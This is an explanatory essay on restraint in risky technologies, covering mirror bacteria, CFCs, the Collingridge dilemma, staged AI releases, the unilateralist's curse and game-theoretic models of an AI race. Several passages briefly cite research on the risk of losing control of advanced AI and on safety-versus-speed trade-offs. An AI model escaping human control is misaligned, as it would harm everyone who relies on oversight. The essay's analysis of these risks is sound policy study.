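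No single body has decided whether mirror organisms may be created. In March 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a precautionary global moratorium. The strongest measure so far is a US policy, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (July 2026), which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It does not forbid privately funded work. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in these rules, notes that banning such work would require further legislation.

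The scientists also disagree about where the prohibition should start. Mirror-image molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields brings a mirror cell closer, even if researchers in neither field aim to build one. The Straits Times suggests closer scrutiny as projects begin to combine the two. It also cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could help people build a mirror bacterium sooner.

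Some of the danger from mirror bacteria is conjecture, and researchers could confirm it fully only by making one. The scientists at Asilomar faced the same difficulty, and their fears turned out to be exaggerated. But they could reasonably test those fears by careful experiment, because they expected to be able to contain most accidents. If a mirror bacterium spread as the 2024 warning describes, researchers would have no chance to correct the mistake.

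| Case | Who decided | Stage | Procedure | What made compliance possible | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Invited scientists, then the NIH | Research | Open letter, show of hands, funding rules | Credit depended on publishing; one main funder | Halt: about seven months. Strict rules: to the end of 1978 |
| Supersonic airliner | US Congress | Building | Votes on the budget | No private money replaced the government's | Since 1971 |
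| Biological weapons | Governments | After some states had built them | Treaty | Low opinion of the weapons; no inspections | In force since 1975; the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| CFCs | Governments | After worldwide adoption | Treaty, tightened by later decisions | Few producers, substitutes, trade limits, aid, air measurements | Since 1989, with one large violation found and reduced |
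| Heritable genome editing | Scientific bodies and national governments | First use in patients | Summit statements, separate national laws | Little medical need; prison in some countries | Broken in 2018, mostly held since |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Scientists, then some funders | Research | Published warning, funding rules | No known project; great difficulty; little benefit | Since December 2024, so far untested |

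### Conditions that helped

Restraint was easiest when it depended on only a few funders or producers. Congress could end the airliner by cutting its funding, the NIH could restrict most gene-splicing laboratories through their grants, and a handful of companies could stop making most CFCs. This works only as long as no one else can fund or do the work. An American funding ban on mirror organisms will weaken if private donors pay for the research, and He Jiankui needed no government's permission to carry out his experiment.

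Of the five conditions that writers on restraint usually look for, the visibility of violations seems to matter most to whether an agreement survives a member that wants to break it. The Soviet Union, one of the most important parties to the treaty banning biological weapons, continued its programme for well over a decade under the treaty, even after a leak that killed dozens of people. The small number of important parties did not help, because the others could not see the violation. When manufacturers broke the ban on CFC-11, scientists detected the emissions in the air and published the evidence within about six years.

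Weak demand and good substitutes both make a technology easier to refuse, as Barnett and colleagues argue. Airlines had ordinary jets, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited. But the case of CFCs complicates this point, because the decision to restrict them created part of the demand for substitutes. Weak demand can also grow later. The Hoover Institution (2025) warns that weapons targeting particular people or groups by their DNA would undermine one of the reasons Nixon gave for abandoning biological weapons.

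Early agreement among experts gave governments a basis for action, especially on mirror bacteria. At Asilomar, the experts agreed more on the need for rules than on the danger. The evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the scientists' laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* likewise lists the threat of government action among the factors that make private restraint more likely. The others are an obvious risk, a small field, and support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals. The paper found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, and describes them as rare.

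Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly because several of the conditions tend to occur together. The CFC agreement had nearly all of them by the end, so it is hard to tell which were necessary.

### Missing cases

Lists like this one undercount restraint, because people remember it when it involved a vote, a treaty or a scandal, while an engineer who quietly drops an idea leaves almost no trace. Berg's postponed experiment would have been forgotten too if nothing had followed from Pollack's telephone call. Abandoned technologies probably leave even less evidence than the burned wooden towers in *No True Scotland*.

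Other gaps make restraint look more successful than it was. A list of stopped technologies leaves out failed attempts to stop one, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. It also leaves out violations that were never discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected and no anthrax spores had escaped at Sverdlovsk, historians might now describe the Biological Weapons Convention as an unqualified success.

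Some of these technologies might also have failed without any decision to stop them. Concorde's poor sales suggest that an American rival would have struggled, although it would have been larger and faster and might have found more customers. People were willing to stop work on mirror bacteria in large part because they had little to gain from it. Refusing a technology with little benefit is still worthwhile when the danger is great, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave if they had to give up something they wanted.

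### How far the cases resemble AI

People worried about AI have looked to this history since at least 2015, when MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of AI, published *The Asilomar Conference*. It introduced Katja Grace's investigation into whether the usual story of the meeting is true and what people might learn from it.

CFCs come closest to AI in commercial value, because companies all over the world sold and used them. Recombinant DNA had no practical application in 1975, though the participants at Asilomar expected some, and the halt ended before an industry depended on it. Supersonic airliners had doubtful prospects, heritable editing has a small possible market, and biological weapons and mirror bacteria have practically none. AI companies already sell their models to large numbers of customers, and no substitute offers the same range of uses. A long halt would therefore take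 away revenue that firms already earn, which the recombinant DNA halt did not do.

The cases differ even more in their military value. The airliner, CFCs and embryo editing offered armed forces little. A mirror bacterium could serve as a weapon, but it would also threaten its owner. Recombinant DNA had military uses, which the Soviet Union pursued in secret. Armed forces want AI for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and they can direct it far more precisely than a germ. Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons therefore don't apply well to AI.

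Some technologies are easier for outsiders to detect than others. An airliner is impossible to hide, CFCs show up in air samples, and university biologists announced their own results. Outsiders can miss an edited embryo or a weapons laboratory for years, and a mirror-bacteria project could probably be concealed too. AI falls between these cases. Training a frontier model takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for. But a company can use a finished model internally without telling anyone, and a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it in private.

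None of the six technologies was at once very profitable, useful to armed forces and hard to replace. However, the Soviet government believed biological weapons would give it an advantage, and it broke the ban on them while publicly supporting it.

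## When to decide: early ignorance and late entrenchment

The scientists at Asilomar acted before anyone knew how great the danger was, while governments restricted CFCs only after the chemicals had spread around the world. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people who try to control a technology generally face one of two difficulties, known together as the Collingridge dilemma. While the technology is new, they could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify interfering. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

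More research before launch can only partly remedy early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that early technologies are still changing, and that many of their effects appear only after people have built the technologies into products, scaled them up and made them part of economic and social life. A careful study of the motor car in 1897 would have described a noisy machine for rich tourists. It could have measured the dust that cars raised, but not their later effect on the growth of suburbs.

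### How entrenchment arises

Collingridge called the later difficulty entrenchment. It is partly financial. A company that has built a factory will keep running it as long as sales cover the running costs, even if the factory was a mistake, so a ban that would have cost little before construction now destroys something valuable. Users also come to depend on the technology, like the people in Graubünden's remote valleys who cannot get to work without a car. Filling stations, repair shops and training courses appear to support cars, while stables close. By then companies, employees and customers have an interest in keeping the technology, and they organise to defend it. Hardly anyone lobbies for the alternative, because nobody has built it or earns a living from it.

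These pressures can reinforce one another. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, using electricity as the example. Planners think a power shortage would be worse than a surplus, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Customers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast seems to have been right. Smaller stations or better insulation look riskier, although they might have served people just as well.

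Competition does not necessarily widen the choice, since rivals may all be trying to improve the same design. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs drove the early choice of reactor and the industry stayed with it. Collingridge also distrusted the experts, who tend to work for the organisations that commissioned the technology. A few experts can dominate a field. In the 1930s, Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

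Neither half of the dilemma always holds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questions all of them. In two of the cases of restraint already described, biologists had strong reasons to fear mirror bacteria before anyone had made one, and governments phased out CFCs despite starting late.

### Options that are cheap to correct

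Collingridge advised people to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer technologies that let them find a mistake quickly and undo it easily. He did not expect better prediction to solve the problem. His approach still requires some advance knowledge, but mostly about the technology itself. According to Genus and Stirling, his warning signs were a long lead time, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A planner can check for all of these before construction starts. Collingridge applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

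For example, a country could meet its demand for electricity with many small power stations or a few very large ones. The large ones may produce cheaper power if everything goes well. But if the design has a fault, the country with small stations can stop after the first few, while the country with large ones has already spent most of the money. Collingridge thought this flexibility was often worth the lost economies of scale, and even said that societies should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps.

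That advice is hard to follow when the technology has no small version, or when the inflexible option is much cheaper. Genus and Stirling add the political objection that Collingridge, who wanted the people affected to share power over technology, did not say how to identify them or how they would get their way against a large company or a ministry. His advice is most useful to someone who already has the authority to choose.

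In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a related case to governments about AI. Technology often moves faster than legislation, and they argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible has overwhelmingly strong reasons to keep as many options open as they can.

The other approach is technology assessment, which means trying to foresee the effects. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, the year after it stopped paying for the supersonic airliner. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office, which wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. It usually set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, but several European parliaments still have similar ones.

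Such an office can inform legislators of what engineers and doctors already know, but it is less able to correct ignorance that everyone shares. It also cannot stop a project, which was Winner's complaint. Constructive technology assessment, developed in the Netherlands, is meant to address that complaint by bringing the findings to designers while they can still change the product.

### A worked example

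Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. If it is good, deploying it now is worth 10, in arbitrary units, and deploying it after a delay is worth 8. If it is harmful, deploying it at scale is worth −50. Deploying now is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.0 on average. Waiting and then deploying anyway is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2, so delay is a loss if we learn nothing in the meantime.

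Suppose that the decision-makers first run a trial at one-tenth scale. If the technology is harmful, the trial does a tenth of the damage, which is 5, and they stop. The average value rises to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7, ignoring whatever the trial itself earns. But some harms appear only at full scale. In that case the trial goes well, the decision-makers proceed to full deployment, and the average value falls back to about 2.2.

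| Choice | If good | If harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −50 | 4.0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy | 8 | −50 | 2.2 |
| Trial reveals the harm | 8 | −5 | 6.7 |
| Trial misses the harm | 8 | −50 | about 2.2 |
| Laboratory work reveals the harm during the delay | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Deploy now, withdraw after a tenth of the damage | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Most real trials fall between the two trials in the table. If a trial has a chance *q* of revealing the harm, it is worth 2.2 + 4.5*q*, which beats immediate deployment when *q* is above 0.4. So a mediocre trial can be worth running, but one that almost never detects anything is worse than no trial, because it takes time and gives false comfort.

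The option in the last row is the best. If people can withdraw a technology quickly, they do not need a trial, because full deployment serves as one and the benefits start at once. With these numbers, deploying now is better than even a perfect trial, but only as long as withdrawal limits the damage to less than 23.

The example leaves out the option of refusing the technology, which is worth zero. If the harm were 100 instead of 50, immediate deployment would be worth −1, so refusing would be better. A trial that revealed the harm would still be worth 6.2. Good trials can therefore make it worthwhile to pursue technologies that a cautious society would otherwise have to turn down.

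### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied the same choice for a whole economy over decades in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, in which case a disaster comes at an unpredictable time and damages the sectors that have adopted it. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one.

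Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when what it gains now exceeds what it risks:

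extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the present value of the total future loss in that case.

This rule explains why adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. Sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer, so those that could suffer least should adopt first. Each time *μ* halves, a given gain can justify twice the loss. A fall from 20% to 10% therefore allows some sectors to adopt, and a fall from 10% to 5% allows a larger group to follow. The new technology also keeps improving, which makes switching more attractive in every sector.

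In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case because faster improvement also makes a disaster worse, and when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. The inputs are also rough. They got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling an estimate of about 10% for existential risk, taken from a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms.

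Private firms adopt sooner than this because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. The model has one representative firm in each sector, so they are not adopting early to beat competitors. A race would add further pressure to adopt early. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. If so, a sector that ought to wait longest might adopt early.

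A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector, at the expected harm that firms ignore. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without changing which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may adopt freely while high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use "sandbox" to mean something closer to the trial in the worked example. Their regulator decides whether an algorithm can be released immediately or must be tested first, then uses the test results to release or withdraw it. They think taxes alone are not enough because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

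### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. They make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something. Gans, an economist who studies innovation, thinks the assumption accounts for much of their case for delay. In his model, harm becomes apparent only when the technology is used, and wider use makes people more likely to notice it. If they can then withdraw the technology, fast adoption is often best, for the same reason as in the last row of the table. Even someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good may want to try it if they are not too pessimistic.

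If adoption is irreversible, Gans's advice depends on what people believed at the start. Optimists should slow down, because they might get stuck with something harmful. Pessimists, who would otherwise refuse, may still want a little adoption so they can learn from it.

Laboratories can test drugs and building materials before anyone sells them. Gans points out that laboratory tests are worse at predicting effects that depend on how people respond. Generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, or help them by acting as a personal tutor, and a short experiment would probably not show which effect is larger after ten years.

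His model treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, but Collingridge argued that reversible adoption tends to become irreversible. People learn more when adoption is fast, but they also have less time before companies and users come to depend on the technology. The argument for learning by using is therefore strongest for harms that appear within months and weak for those that take ten years, because by then it may no longer be possible to withdraw the technology.

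Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. In it, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and it may care less than the public about the harms, or gain more from success. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have spread by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposed a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. Both schemes need a regulator who can measure how far the technology has spread and enforce an absolute limit.

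### When delay is costly

In the worked example, a delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. If a delayed technology were worth only 5, a perfect trial would be worth 4.0, no better than deploying immediately. Even the prospect of regulation can slow useful work. Gans cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability.

Some people think that delaying superintelligence would let people die who might have been saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and a superintelligent system might find ways to prevent this, so Bostrom concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause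 briefly before full deployment. In *full speed ahead* (listed under Haggstrom), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration that the paper favours abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on considering only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would readily accept a few years' delay to reduce the risk that those generations never live.

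Delay can also let a rival catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, safety research must halve the danger of the final model almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all the laboratory's computing power. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

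Doing safety research first and then developing the models at the original pace can keep both promises. By the time development starts, the laboratory has more computing power, so development takes a smaller share and safety research can continue alongside it. At the lowest productivity for which this works, Gan calculates an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures illustrate the trade-off but do not estimate the actual danger, because he took the 75% and other inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

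### Releasing AI in stages

AI developers can act on some of this by releasing a model in stages. They test it internally, give it to selected customers, and then open it to the public as a hosted service. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February and three larger ones over the next nine months, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse.

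The public can take up a hosted model quickly. Gans reports an analyst's estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022. By October 2025, OpenAI was claiming 800 million weekly users. If a developer releases a model to selected customers a few weeks before the general public, those weeks may therefore be the last time it could withdraw the model with few people noticing.

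These figures measure use, which differs from entrenchment because a person who tries a chatbot can stop tomorrow without losing anything. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 40 or 60 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, which concerns whole sectors changing their production methods. By Collingridge's signs, AI is a mixed case. Its data centres are large, expensive and specialised, but a developer can alter or remove a hosted model in a day (the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a recent case). Doing so becomes harder once customers depend on the model.

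Limited release is good at finding harms that a small number of users would encounter, such as dangerous instructions or faulty code. It is much worse at finding harms that depend on how many people use the model, such as effects on entry-level jobs or on what people believe during an election. For those harms, *q* may well be below the 0.4 that made a trial worthwhile. A developer could improve the odds of finding them by releasing the model to a whole town or profession, where effects on a group would show. The trial also needs someone willing to stop if the results are bad, and a company that has already announced a launch date may not be.

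Publishing a model's weights rules out the best row in the table, because the developer cannot recall the copies. If a hidden harm emerges, the damage is likely to be closer to 50 than to 5. The developer also cannot reliably limit published weights to a tenth of the users. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

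A developer could run the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights a year or two later. This would reveal many of the harms, but not those that arise when people retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which users of the hosted version cannot do. Testers would have to try that themselves before the developer publishes the weights. In GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI could hold back the larger versions while it watched the smaller ones, but it could not take back any version it had published.

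The irreversibility of releasing an open-weight model has some advantages for users. A hospital that runs its own copy does not lose it when the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes its mind about offering the model. Collingridge disliked dependence on a single supplier and might have seen this as an advantage. But people who want to use the model for an attack can also keep their copies, and nobody can take the model back from them.

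## Why separate decisions produce results that few wanted

A single developer can publish a model's weights even if every other developer with a similar model has decided not to. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), even a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on computers that nobody monitors, so the one developer who published it would in effect have decided for all the others.

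When people decide separately, there are two ways they can reach a result that most of them would have rejected. They may disagree about whether a technology is good, and the most optimistic of them goes ahead. Or they may be in a race, in which each developer moves faster or less carefully than it would like because rivals may get ahead. Better evidence about the technology can settle a disagreement, but it may not stop a race, because the developers may already agree about the danger.

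### When everyone means well

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an imaginary case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. One decides the opposite and sprays, and the whole world cools by almost a degree. All twenty want what is best for the world, and none is biased towards action. Some overestimate the benefit of spraying and others underestimate it, but only an overestimate leads to spraying, and one is enough. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

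The risk grows with the number of actors. Suppose that *n* actors judge a harmful technology independently, and that each has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one. Each judges correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find *p*, Bostrom and his co-authors assume that each actor's estimate is the technology's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, an actor goes ahead only when its error is larger than +1, which has a probability of about 0.16.

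| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that someone does, true value −1 | Chance that someone does, true value −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

If the five actors instead averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistake when the true value is −1 would be about 1%. Together they have enough information to decide well, but when they act separately, the highest estimate alone determines the outcome.

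The formula assumes the errors are independent. If all five actors rely on the same flawed study, they will make the same mistake. The chance then stays close to 16%, and averaging does not help.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one actor can block something. If a technology is worth +1 and each of five actors has a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it.

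Bostrom and colleagues also give real examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, which had almost no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. He wanted rabbits to hunt, so he was not acting purely for the common good, but he seems to have misjudged the danger. In the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive* magazine deduced the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that this mattered more than the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

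### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good. When any member of a group could act alone, each should become less willing to act, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards action. Likewise, when any member could block an initiative, each should become less willing to block it. They suggest three ways to follow the principle.

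The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they do not know who the others are, or if they still disagree after talking. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as with the design of a weapon.

Actors who cannot talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. An actor who wants to go ahead should imagine being the only one who does, and consider what the others' reluctance would imply about its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be when good and bad technologies are equally likely. Two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 before going ahead, and four should each require about 1. For four actors, the higher threshold reduces the chance of launching a technology worth −1 from 50% to 9%, and they would still launch a technology worth +1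 about 94% of the time. But each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to reason in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can usually manage such calculations.

The third way, summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought," is to let the group decide and obey its decision while continuing to disagree with it. Actors can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they cannot hold one, imagine how it would go. With five actors and a technology worth −1, a majority would wrongly approve it only about 3% of the time. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would bring the risk back down to 16%, because only one person could then make the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues count the pause in recombinant DNA research before Asilomar as an example of scientists setting up a group procedure where none existed.

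National laws are less useful when the effects cross borders. If each country decides for itself, the most enthusiastic country will allow the technology, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too. A vote among those able to go ahead also leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop. If AI companies voted on whether to release a certain kind of model, a company that had refused to build one would have no vote.

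### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

The principle's proponents concede that history does not clearly support it. Many people who are now admired acted against the opinion of nearly everyone around them. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and called this embarrassing. The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not.

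The paper offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. Past societies may also have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone partly offset that hostility. If the hostility persists, removing only the curse could make things worse. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Scientists and inventors who acted alone were in a sense all making the same bet, that new knowledge would turn out to be beneficial, so their many successes should not be counted as independent tests.

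*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists people whose unilateral acts did great good, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress in almost every field. It also argues that anyone who wants to stop a particular action should give evidence of that action's harms.

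This is a good objection to applying the principle everywhere, but we can learn little about the curse itself from these examples. The curse involves people who want the same good but estimate it differently, and Tubman and the slaveholders did not want the same good. A commenter makes the same point about Ellsberg, since many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis fits better, because doctors on both sides wanted their patients to live. But the curse does the most damage when one person's decision affects everyone and nobody can undo it. Semmelweis did not commit any other hospital to handwashing by washing his own hands, and a doctor who tried it could stop the next day.

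Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions already control it in much of ordinary life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Most new businesses fail, yet society gains from letting optimists try. He also finds it hard to imagine a single city starting to cool the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because international negotiation would normally come first.

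In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where institutions have had little experience to learn from. In 2016 he named future AI as an example of all three. He added that large technology companies need to be especially careful, because they can release a product to so many people that governments may struggle to withdraw it. A small company can usually rely more on regulators to correct its mistakes.

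### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a race, developers may fully agree about the danger and still go ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build AI that can do most economically and militarily important thinking. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to finish first. If either country accelerates, both face the same expected harm from a possible catastrophe.

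Suppose that finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. A country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of finishing first. If both countries accelerate, or neither does, each has a 50% chance. If the shared cost is 1, the expected payoff for a country that accelerates alone is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. The first number in each cell of the table is country A's payoff.

| Shared cost 1 | B holds back | B accelerates |
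|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country A does better by accelerating whether B holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). The same is true of B, so both accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help unless someone can enforce it, because each country gains by breaking it.

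If the shared cost rises to 4 and nothing else changes, the countries face an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

| Shared cost 4 | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does (6 instead of 4), and accelerates only if it expects B to accelerate (2 instead of 0). Both would hold back if each were sure the other would. The change happens at a cost of 2, the amount a country expects to gain in the race by accelerating.

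The greater the danger, the less sure A needs to be that B will hold back. A should hold back if its confidence that B will too is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared harm. With a gain of 2 and a harm of 4, the threshold is 50%. With a harm of 10, it falls to 20%. In an assurance game, inspections can be enough to sustain an agreement, because each country wants to comply once it can see the other complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs penalties or rewards.

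Writers disagree about which payoff table describes AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once developers put the chance of disaster above 10%. The heads of Anthropic and xAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have both given figures of 10% or more. But the threshold rises to 50% for someone who thinks winning would be as good as disaster would be bad, and a commenter notes that leaders who hope AI will save them from ageing may value winning very highly. Estimates of the risk also differ. A developer that puts it at 2% may want to accelerate whatever the others do, and rivals who know this will accelerate too, even if they are much more worried.

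Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion for governments, though they call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify a race, the race would also raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. Governments that care most about survival should then prefer to cooperate.

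Real developers can also change pace as they watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can slow to the pace of safety research purely out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last. In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is small but enough to make the leader race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by waiting for it. However, a leader that starts far ahead of safety research may keep racing because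 waiting would lose it too much profit.

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. If each player must make the same choice throughout, mutual safety is stable only when the maximum disaster risk from unsafe development is about 52% or more. Mutual unsafe development also remains stable until that risk reaches about 92%. The exploratory results suggest that players took more risks when they fell behind and responded to what their rivals did.

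### More competitors and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the danger of an AI race depends on the number of competitors and on what they know about each other. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

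Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams or greater enmity lower *s*, while a larger *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

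| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
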